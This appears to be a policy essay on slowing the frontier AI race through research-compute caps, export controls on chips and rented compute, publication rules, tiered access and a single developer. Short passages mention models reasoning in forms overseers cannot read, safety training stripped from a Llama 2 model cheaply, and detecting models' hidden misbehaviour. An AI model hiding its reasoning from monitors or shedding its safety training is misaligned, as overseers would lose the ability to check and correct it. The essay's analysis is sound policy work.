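Dean and Larsen want the reports to carry legal liability. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish under California's SB 53, and then moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Executives who could face penalties for a false report would have more reason to check the figures themselves.

Labs do not yet keep records this detailed. Gan notes that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and does not assess it job by job. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels from one week in 2026. Better records would be useful even before any cap, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms can hold back only if each soon notices when the other speeds up. A fortnightly report would show a sudden shift of compute into research long before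 a new model reached customers.

### Would customers pay for the slowdown?

In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that only serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, or about 2.7 times. Selling the extra compute could partly compensate labs for the lost research, but only if customers want that much more. Gan cites short-run estimates that the price elasticity of demand for model output is just above one, so cutting the price by 1 percent raises sales by slightly more than 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1.1, labs that cut prices enough to sell 2.7 times as much would increase their revenue by only about 9 percent.

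Labs would earn more if they are now turning customers away. Anthropic has said that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Over time, businesses would probably also find new uses for cheaper AI.

If a lab keeps compute for research while customers are waiting, Gan infers that it values another unit of research compute more than the revenue from selling it. The lab would therefore expect to lose overall if it cut research alone, though it would lose less under a common cap that also held back its rivals.

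Compute for more safety work can come from capability research or from customers. Gan compares the two using a model of one regulated lab, with the same 18-month takeoff period as before. In the main scenario, each unit taken from research reduces the danger about 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers, because slower research also gives safety researchers more time. But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free once capability research ends.

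In Gan's model, if customers could use all those chips straight away, less would be lost by taking some compute from them during the takeoff period than by taking it from research. If they could not, some compute should come from research too. The answer also depends on how much of its compute a lab spends on research to begin with. Above 64 percent, each point taken from research causes so little delay that taking compute from research loses less in both cases. Anthropic may be above that level, since it spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than paying customers. An estimate for OpenAI in 2025 put research at only about half.

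Gan's results also suggest that a constant minimum for safety research is a poor use of compute taken from customers. In the model, two plans each reduce the value of customers' services by 11.5 percent during the takeoff period, and neither slows capability research. Spreading the extra safety work evenly lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Starting with more than a third of the lab's compute on safety and later returning to 5 percent lowers it to 51 percent, because early findings protect people for longer. The model leaves out rivals, though, and racing labs might respond to better safety by moving more compute into capability research, which a research cap would prevent.

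### Research that does both

Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count such work as capability research, so labs could not avoid the cap by labeling it safety research. But labs would then have to fit this work under the cap alongside projects that only make models stronger, and might drop some valuable safety work as a result.

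The August plan would count the same project towards the safety minimum if the lab published it. That would spare the auditors a difficult judgment, but every other developer could then use any gain in capability from the project.

Gan tests how much this overlap matters by choosing a fixed allocation before the regulator knows how safety research works. If safety research does not advance capability, the chance of catastrophe under the fixed rule is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the best comparable rule chosen with full knowledge. If safety research might advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed chips. In this exercise, learning whether safety research also advances capability is worth more than learning how productive it is.

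### A cap or tradable permits?

A share cap is easier to write into law than a permit scheme. The same percentage applies to every lab, so officials do not have to decide how many permits to issue or who receives them. But a share cap is harder to enforce, because auditors have to know what the hardware is doing, while inspectors checking permits to install chips mainly have to count it.

Without trading, regulators also have no market price to show how much the limit costs the labs, and the government gets no auction revenue. The efficiency loss may be small. In the earlier example of two labs and eight units of research, trading made the labs 4 better off in total than an equal split. If both had instead cut their research by a third, from 8 and 4 units to 5.3 and 2.7, they would have been about 3.6 better off than under the equal split, without any trading. The proportional cut does nearly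 as well as trading because the lab that valued research more was already doing more of it.

Large labs would keep their lead under a cap on the share of its compute each lab could use for capability research. With a 15 percent limit, a lab with 100 units of compute could use 15 for this research, while a lab with 40 could use 6. A hard cap of 10 units each would let the smaller lab catch up. Equal percentage cuts would still leave the ratio between the two labs unchanged, whereas trading widened the larger lab's lead in the permit example.

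A share cap also rewards labs for expanding, because a lab with more total compute can do more capability research. A lab at a 15 percent limit has to add almost seven units of compute to use one more for capability research, and the rest must go to other work. That makes research more expensive, but a company with a large business serving customers could afford it more easily than a small developer, which conflicts with Fist and colleagues' aim of not concentrating power. If the total number of permits were fixed instead, more research at one lab would mean less at another.

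Neither system would restrain developers it did not cover. Most AI compute is probably outside the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, although the top labs' share could become much larger within a few years. An American rule would not cover foreign labs either, though ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that such limits would probably shrink the American lead without ending it.

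### Is compute a good enough measure of danger?

Several AI laws already use compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An American executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, concluded that regulators should not use such thresholds alone.

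Training compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before they begin, there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, and data-centre operators may be able to confirm it. But models for text, images and video need very different amounts, and better algorithms quickly make any threshold out of date. Developers are also shifting compute from training to answering questions, and training on the output of other models makes compute harder to count. Nor does compute measure how widely people will use a model or for what. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest using compute, if at all, as a simple first filter to find developers that may need closer attention.

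Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, go further and would regulate AI systems based on how people use them. They point out that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large general one. Similarly, they argue, inexperienced teenagers speeding in small Fiats are more dangerous than careful drivers in heavy pickups.

These objections are strongest against rules that use a model's size to predict the harm its users will do. A research-share cap is meant to slow the development of new capabilities, so it matters less that compute is a poor predictor of how people will use them. The cap also covers more than a training threshold. It counts experiments, the preparation of training data and the use of AI models inside the lab, so a lab could not avoid it by moving compute from training to these activities.

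Better algorithms would weaken a share cap, as they would a cap on permits. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, 15 units of research compute would achieve as much a year from now as 52 units do today, unless the cap also slowed the search for better methods.

Lifland and colleagues propose adjusting the shares as measured capability rises. This would help because regulators could tighten the limit when models improved faster than expected. But tests can miss dangerous capabilities, and a general ability score is a poor measure of how well people can control the system.

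## Does controlling who can buy AI chips slow the race?

The United States already influences how much frontier compute other countries can have. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the best AI chips, and American law lets the government require a licence to sell them abroad or pass them on afterwards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the licences. These export controls are exclusion rights that restrict other countries' compute but not America's own.

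### A quota for most of the world

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited the number of chips that most countries could buy. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips without a licence. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. The remaining countries could expect approval up to a national cap, which for most was a total of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s for 2025 to 2027. A single buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

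The rule also limited where large cloud companies could put their chips. To get a single authorisation for data centres worldwide, a company had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) infers that the aim was to keep large training runs in the United States and trusted countries, and to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative.

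Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, so nobody knows whether the national caps would have worked. The administration said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

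### One chip for China for every two at home

The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China. In January 2026, BIS began to consider, case by case, applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), sellers must show that the exports will not reduce the chip production available to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Under the text in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.

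If Nvidia sold a million H200s at home, it could therefore sell up to 500,000 to China. The rule limits China's share of each product with a ratio, like the one in the 1922 naval treaty, but it sets no fixed total, so overall sales can grow.

Being allowed to apply for chips does not give a company the right to buy them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without a decision.

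### Renting what they could not buy

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. An engineer in Shanghai could train a model on chips in Malaysia without the chips entering China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that such contracts often ran for five to seven years and were legal, even for data centres inside the United States. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing power, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

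On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule on rented compute. It took effect three days later and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. BIS says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s. The rule also covers companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes, and it considers where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Access through an intermediary counts towards the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot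 avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites.

The rule also covers chips already in place. A foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Operators already doing so have 90 days to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company.

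BIS relies on chip sellers to question their customers. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by not asking. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the seller must resolve the matter before shipping. Operators that continue without a licence risk losing access to future chips, which could be a heavy penalty because hardware soon becomes outdated. Sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

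The rule's largest gap is that it does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of this compute was for recommendations, the rule would exempt much of the compute it was meant to restrict. BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what factors it will consider.

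### How many months does the rule buy?

ChinaTalk modeled China's compute supply and estimated that rented chips make up about a fifth of it. But rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. These estimates are uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of all Chinese compute at more than a third. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower end more likely.

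ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later China's frontier compute reaches a given level. Frontier compute here means chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. If the effect stays proportional, stopping half would delay China's compute by five or six months. About half of the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty over how much rented compute the rule will stop.

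A delay in compute does not produce an equal delay in capability. The Institute for Progress, whose work ChinaTalk summarises in a later article, estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs and that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. Losing all of its rented compute would cut China's frontier compute by a third and raise the American advantage from 16 to 24 times. By this rough arithmetic, the rule would add about two months to the lead in capability. The gain would be larger if Chinese companies would otherwise have rented much more.

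Early reports suggest the rule has had some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, a Chinese lab, postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asia. But the rule is only weeks old, and companies are still waiting to learn how BIS will treat their applications.

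### What is a lead for?

Supporters of export controls often argue that the controls make it easier to be cautious. The Institute for Progress wants a longer lead to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. *2028*, a policy paper from Anthropic, argues that stopping export-control evasion and the copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it expects would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

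A longer lead does give a lab more room to slow down. A lab that is seven months ahead can stop for seven months before a rival moving at the same speed as before catches up, and a lab with an 18-month lead can spend much longer on testing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader uses up the safety margin, so a pause by the leader would directly help restore it.

A lead makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee one. In Stafford and Trager's model, a state that is far enough ahead prefers to race because it will probably win anyway. The White House's AI plan is called "Winning the Race", and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that "every month counts" because China is so close. If that is why the government wants to race, a longer lead might reduce the pressure to do so. But American labs also compete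 with each other. OpenAI cannot use the national lead to do more testing without falling behind Anthropic or Google, so this competition would continue even if every Chinese lab closed.

Critics reply that excluding rivals encourages them to build their own chip supply. Hass (2026) argues in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* that Chinese policymakers have reason to pursue complete self-reliance in semiconductors. In an interview with AI Proem, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the controls have pushed China to improve its chips, manufacturing tools, memory and software together. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips.

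China's ambition to build its own chip industry predates the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, China set a goal in 2014 of having a world-leading semiconductor industry by 2030, and the United States began tightening its controls on advanced semiconductors in 2018. The controls may have made the goal more urgent. For now, they also make it more expensive for Chinese companies to compete. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that these companies pay about 60 percent more for compute than they would without the controls. The trade-off is between a larger lead now and less influence later. If China could make all the chips it needed, the United States could no longer limit China's compute or, as Belfield proposes, offer it chips in return for safety rules.

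Exclusion can also make an agreement harder to reach. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that American licence reviews require applicants to reveal their customers and even the design of their models, while the United States reveals nothing comparable. Mutual restraint depends on each side seeing what the other does, so one-way inspection is not enough. Countries other than China may also look for alternatives. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries under the Diffusion Rule's caps might jointly build a moderately advanced AI industry outside American control.

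### What happens to Chinese labs if American labs slow down?

Much of China's progress in AI comes from following American labs closely, according to an analysis published by ChinaTalk in December 2026. Chinese labs train on the output of American models, a practice called distillation, and they can wait for American labs to show which methods work. They can also buy training data and practice environments a few months later for a fraction of the original price. The analysis therefore disputes an assumption often made by opponents of a slowdown, that China would continue at its present speed and take the lead.

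Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds two months because American labs often keep their best models internal before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. To estimate how much China gains by following American labs, ChinaTalk starts from the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that China's shortage of compute should set it back. Without any way to follow, China would therefore be about 13 to 14 months behind. ChinaTalk suspects the true benefit is somewhat larger, because distillation is only one of several ways to follow.

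The evidence for these figures is thin. The Institute for Progress relied partly on an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The experiment shows that distillation works, but not how many months a whole industry gains from it. Other ideas spread without access to a rival's model. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

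ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, American labs continue their research but test each new model for longer before releasing it. If Chinese labs gain six months by following American ones, and American labs delay their releases by six months, the Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. The delay would give testers more time, but it would not slow capability research. It would also hide more of each lab's progress from its rivals.

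The other kind of slowdown limits what labs put into research, such as compute. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a substantial part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Larsen and Dean's proposed 15 percent cap would cut a lab's research compute by a factor of about 4.4. If Chinese labs made no similar cut, a 16-fold American compute advantage would shrink to 3.6-fold. At a little over three months per doubling, the American lead would fall from about 13 months to about six. If distillation still closed half of that lead, about three months would remain.

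The result looks worse if we compare one American lab with one Chinese lab. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the national compute advantage at nine to one, but gives a leading American lab only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The same cap would leave that American lab with about 80 percent of its rival's research compute. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, close to Gan's assumption that doubling the speed takes four times the compute. With 80 percent of the compute, the American lab would therefore work at about 89 percent of its rival's speed and lose a little over a month of its lead in a year. It would lose more if the rival also learned from its models.

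Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down, partly because it could set its research compute at twice China's and use the rest for safety, security and customers. He also considers risks, including export controls failing or China combining its labs' compute in one project. That project would face separate American labs, and an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of one Chinese rival could have much less than several of those rivals combined.

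### Excluding a rival or limiting oneself

The earlier example of labs that share a loss can show how these policies differ. Suppose countries A and B each gain 10 per unit of their own speed. The total loss is half the square of their combined speed, and each country bears half of that loss. A country that faces no limit chooses the speed that is best for itself.

| Arrangement | A's speed | B's speed | Total speed | A's net gain | B's net gain |
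|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A holds B to 4 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 60 | −60 |
| A limits only itself, to 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 | −50 | 50 |
| A holds B to 4 and itself to 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Both agree to a limit of 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

When A excludes B, A's share of total speed rises from a half to four fifths. The total does not fall, because A speeds up, as the lab without a quota did in the earlier example. Total speed falls only when both countries have limits.

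Holding B to 4 would lower the total to 14 if a shortage of chips kept A at 10, but the controls can free up chips for A. Factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips at a time, so a chip that a Chinese company is barred from buying will probably go to someone else, often an American lab. The January 2026 rule explicitly protects that supply by barring exports to China that would reduce what American customers can get.

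Controls on a rival can make a limit at home safer. In the example, A loses 50 if it slows down alone, but gains 35 if it slows down while holding B back. This is the strongest argument for combining export controls with a research cap. But A gains 60 if it holds B back without limiting itself, so its government would have to give up 25 to slow the race.

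## Should models and research findings be kept exclusive or shared?

A country that cannot buy the best chips, or a lab that has fallen behind a domestic rival, can still narrow the gap by learning how the leader builds its models. One response is to make knowledge more exclusive, through secrecy, patents or limits on who may use a model, so that followers cannot catch up easily and the leader has less need to hurry. The opposite response is to make labs share their findings, so that none can gain a lead by hurrying.

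### Secrets, patents and a secure lead

A patent keeps rivals from using a method but requires the inventor to publish it. Secrecy protects the method only until rivals discover it themselves or hire someone who knows it. Patents are a poor fit for AI training methods because rivals could use a patented method without being detected. Publication would also teach the method to labs in countries where the patent has no force.

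Labs were more open in 2017, when companies such as Google and Facebook regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* attributes this partly to recruitment, since talented researchers want to show future employers what they can do. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that openness does not guarantee transparency. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish model weights, but they are among ten companies that disclosed no key information about their environmental impact.

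Bostrom argues for exclusion because a leader may need time near the end of development. Some safety mechanisms may be impossible to build and test until the rest of the system is ready. A large lead also lets a lab use a safer system that runs more slowly.

But a lead is worth more if rivals cannot erode it, so labs would compete harder to get one. Secrecy also hides each lab's progress, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

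### If every lab published at once

Gan works out that if three labs published every capability finding immediately, they would all work from one shared frontier and reach the end of the takeoff period on the same date. That frontier would advance according to the average fraction of compute they spent on capability research.

Suppose one of three labs considers a small increase in research that would bring its arrival forward by a month if it kept its findings secret. If it published them, the increase would raise the three labs' average by only a third as much, and all three would arrive a third of a month sooner. The table compares the gains in the two cases as percentages of the lab's expected payoff. The value of a month is again the hazard that a month's delay would avoid.

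| | Findings kept secret | Findings published at once |
|---|---|---|
| The lab arrives sooner by | 1 month | 1/3 month |
| Its rivals arrive sooner by | 0 | 1/3 month |
| Gain from earning money sooner | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Gain from better odds of leading the market | 2.5 | 0 |
| Loss from added danger | 1/3 of the value of a month | 1/3 of the value of a month |
| The lab holds back if the value of a month is at least | 8.25 | 0.25 |

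When labs share their findings, none can arrive before the others, so the contest disappears and each lab keeps its one-in-three chance of the prize. The hazard externality also disappears, although the loss is the same in both columns. A lab that keeps its findings secret gets its income a full month sooner and bears a third of the added danger. If it publishes, it bears the same loss but gets its income only a third of a month sooner, so it weighs time against danger in the same proportion as the whole industry would. The hurdle therefore falls from N*r* + κ(N − 1)π to *r*, however many labs there are.

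The labs would settle at the slow pace of the common rule. The result fixes only their average research share, so one of the three labs could do all the research.

Because Gan uses an average, three labs that pool their findings go no faster than one lab would alone. Real labs that pooled their findings would avoid repeating one another's experiments and could go faster for the same effort. Under ideal publication this would not matter, because the labs would do less research to keep the same pace. If publication were incomplete and labs still had a reason to race, pooling could speed them up.

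Publishing findings also differs from the compute reports that Dean and Larsen propose. Rivals learn from a report how much research a lab is doing but not the results, so the lab can still get ahead.

### Late, partial and foreign

Gan lists three ways in which publication falls short in practice. One is that a lab may publish after a delay, which lets it keep a head start for that long and brings back part of the contest. With a six-month delay, a lab could stay up to six months ahead of two equally matched rivals, which in Gan's model would raise its chance of leading the market from 33 to 44 percent.

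Labs may also withhold some findings. A lab that did so would have everyone else's published work as well as the findings it kept secret, so a publication rule needs inspectors, just as a quota does. For the same reason, a lab that published while its rivals did not could never get ahead of them.

Foreign labs would read the findings too. Gan leaves these labs out of the model but notes that publishing only to domestic labs would require limiting foreign access. Chinese labs already follow American ones closely, and full publication would let them do so without the delay or cost of copying. The United States would still keep its advantage in compute.

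Even if every lab published everything, the race might continue as a contest to build data centres. Bostrom observes that once everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. A lab with twice as many chips as its rivals could train a model with the published method sooner. A publication rule would therefore work better alongside a limit on compute.

Bostrom is more pessimistic about openness than Gan. He expects it to bring more developers close to the frontier, so that the leading developer could not pause without being overtaken. A large enough group of developers would probably include one willing to proceed without adequate safeguards. In Gan's ideal case, that developer would gain little because its final discovery would become public at once. Bostrom considers a developer that takes the final step and keeps the advantage. Partial publication could therefore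 be worse than full publication or full secrecy, because it would bring in more rivals and still leave them a private advantage to win.

### Plan A's public laboratories

The AI Futures Project's Plan A comes close to Gan's ideal. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, calls its arrangement "total research transparency". Companies would still own their data centres, but those used for research would be on shared campuses. American and Chinese monitors there would make sure every company logged its activity. Nearly all algorithms, code and experimental results would become public. Anyone could buy compute on a campus and run experiments on unfinished models.

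Model weights and much of the training data would stay in a database that no person could view directly. With all outgoing data limited to about one megabyte per second, stealing a 10-terabyte file of weights would take almost four months. Users would bid for the outgoing capacity, and a public database would keep a copy of whatever left the campus.

The plan gives an example of how making research public would change labs' incentives. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Models that reasoned in a form nobody could read might perform better. While research is secret, each lab has a reason to work on such models in case a rival does so first. If research were public, a lab would see any serious attempt by a rival and would gain no lasting advantage from succeeding itself.

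However, the plan calls for openness mainly so that outside experts can check claims about safety, rather than to slow the race. The authors worry most about bad decisions by regulators and companies. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, describes how hard such checks are now. For a recent report on risks at AI companies, METR had to justify each question in advance and could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

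The main cost is that secret projects could use the published algorithms. The supplement gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks (percent) |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67 |
| Researchers work inside a guarded site but may go home, and only approved reports come out | 47 |
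| Researchers stay inside the site and send nothing out | 14 |

If these guesses are about right, the middle arrangement looks like a poor way to slow the race. Almost half of the progress would leak anyway, because researchers remember what they have learned, and companies would still have secrets worth competing for. Plan A deals with leaks mainly by limiting the discovery of new algorithms, so it relies on rules about speed as well as on openness.

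### Would anyone still invent?

Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab, objects that compulsory disclosure would weaken property rights and reduce the incentive to find new algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, quotes his criticism and replies that the plan is meant to weaken that incentive, because nobody can take back a discovery once it is widely known.

Bostrom thinks there may be no general answer to whether disclosure would slow invention, though both sides assume it would. Inventors can profit from being the first to apply an idea, or from owning something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a better way to extract ore gets more out of its own deposits even if competitors copy the method. A lab with many chips is in a similar position. Sharing findings also saves researchers from duplicating work, which could speed up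 progress even if companies spent less on research.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but questions how governments would act on it. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until both countries ban it. The plan has no agreed procedure for settling such disputes, so governments could learn of a danger through openness and still fail to stop it. The critique also warns that the monitoring system would let governments read most of what people ask AI systems, because only a small part of the world's compute could run without keeping records.

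The supplement admits that openness could also discourage some safety research, because companies might avoid studying how their models misbehave if they could not keep embarrassing results private. It also expects leading companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose openness. Planned Obsolescence agrees that openness would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China, and says a weaker system based on outside auditors is more likely. One of Plan A's authors says in a comment on the reply to Krier that the plan could work with less openness.

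### Who gets to use the strongest models?

A lab that keeps its weights private can choose who uses the model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited the most capable versions of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra to selected users.

Such limits mainly protect against misuse. Fewer people can try to use the model for something like a cyberattack, and the company knows who they are and can cut them off. The protection lasts only until someone else releases an equally capable model with fewer restrictions.

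The effect on the race is less clear. A restricted model earns less from customers, which makes being first less rewarding. It also gives rivals fewer chances to train on its answers, which makes the leader's position more secure. But restricting users doesn't limit the speed of capability research, because the lab can still use the model for its own research. It may even free chips for that research that would otherwise serve customers.

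A restricted release leaves a wider gap between what a lab's staff can use and what the public can use than a general release would, but a slightly narrower one than keeping the model inside the company, because some outsiders see what it can do. Plan A's shorter-term proposals include limiting this gap, and the critique of the scenario supports that because more people would understand AI and share in its benefits. A lab could reduce the harm from secrecy by including independent evaluators among its selected users, even if the public had to wait.

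### Access in three tiers

When companies limit access to a model, they currently choose the users themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the conditions for access instead.

| Tier | Purpose | Who may use it | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
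| 2 | Research and development | Users who meet conditions that tighten as capability rises | Sometimes |
| 3 | Frontier work with serious consequences | Approved organisations, with full records of use | No |

A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these factors indicated different tiers, the highest would apply, so a company could not put a powerful model in the first tier by calling it a teaching tool, and a less capable model might move up a tier if it could act for long periods without supervision.

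The tiers would give companies less discretion over who benefits from the strongest models, but would not slow the labs that build those models. Toh and Jain pair the tiers with a separate limit on how capable any system may become, which would directly restrict the race.

### What is safe to share?

The case for sharing is strongest for safety methods. A good test for dangerous behaviour protects more people if every lab uses it, and a rival that adopts it takes nothing away from the lab that developed it. The benefit may be smaller than it looks. Bostrom expects labs to share much of their safety work anyway, and racing labs in Gan's model would respond by speeding up, which would cancel part of the safety gain. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so labs and regulators would have to treat these partly as capability findings.

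Sharing capability methods has the stronger theoretical case if all the leading labs, including foreign ones, publish promptly and something also limits compute. Otherwise, secrecy is the more cautious choice, because a government can order publication later but cannot reverse it. Controlling chips makes publication less dangerous, since a secret project that copies published algorithms still needs hardware to run them, although better algorithms would weaken that protection by reducing the hardware needed.

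Publishing weights would shrink the prize even more than publishing methods would, because customers could run the winner's model without paying the winner. But it would also be more dangerous at the frontier. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 of compute. Training a comparable model from published code would cost far more. A company can't monitor, correct or withdraw copies that others have downloaded, and a safety test of the original is weak evidence about altered versions. For small teaching models, the worst possible harm is limited, and the benefits of open weights, such as private use and adaptation to neglected languages, are more important.

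Keeping frontier weights exclusive makes some independent checks harder. The reply to Krier argues that training code is easier to audit than weights, which people cannot yet interpret well. A commenter disagrees because several ways of detecting a model's hidden misbehaviour require access to the weights. Outside researchers could run such tests on a lab's computers without copying the weights, much as Plan A would let them experiment on unfinished models.

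## Would a single exclusive developer remove the race?

A government could remove the reason to rush for market leadership by giving one developer the exclusive right to work at the frontier, since that developer would have no rivals. Labs would also have no reason to rush if they all published their findings, because none could get ahead.

### One lab in the race model

Gan's racing hurdle, the safety gain a lab requires before it will delay by a month, is N*r* + κ(N − 1)π. Gan states the formula for two or more labs, but it can be extended to one. With one lab, the contest term, κ(N − 1)π, is zero because there is no rival to take the prize from, and N*r* becomes *r*. The hurdle falls to 0.25 percent a month, the same as under a common rule. The takeoff period would last 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

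These figures assume that one lab creates as much danger as three labs with the same research share. If each lab instead adds its own danger, a single lab creates a third as much. It then has less reason to wait, so by the same formulas it would finish after 55 months, with about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe.

Most of the benefit comes from the last merger. Going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, and going from two to one lowers it to 6 percent. A government that allowed the first merger but kept two labs for the sake of competition would get less than a third of the total reduction.

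A sole developer with several research teams would collect the prize whichever team finished first, and would bear its share of the danger from all of them. The teams might still compete for prestige, but the developer would gain nothing by letting them rush.

### What a sole owner leaves out

A sole owner still ignores other people's losses. Suppose people outside the company would lose nine times as much as the owner in a catastrophe and would gain nothing from AI arriving earlier. Society should then accept a month's delay for a safety gain of 0.025 percent, a tenth of the gain the owner requires. The difference would be smaller if delay also postponed benefits to the public, such as new medicines.

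The chance of catastrophe also depends on the owner's patience. Gan assumes that the owner discounts future income at 3 percent a year, but investors in a risky company probably expect a return closer to 9 percent. At 9 percent, the owner's hurdle would be 0.75 percent a month, and the chance of catastrophe would double to 12 percent.

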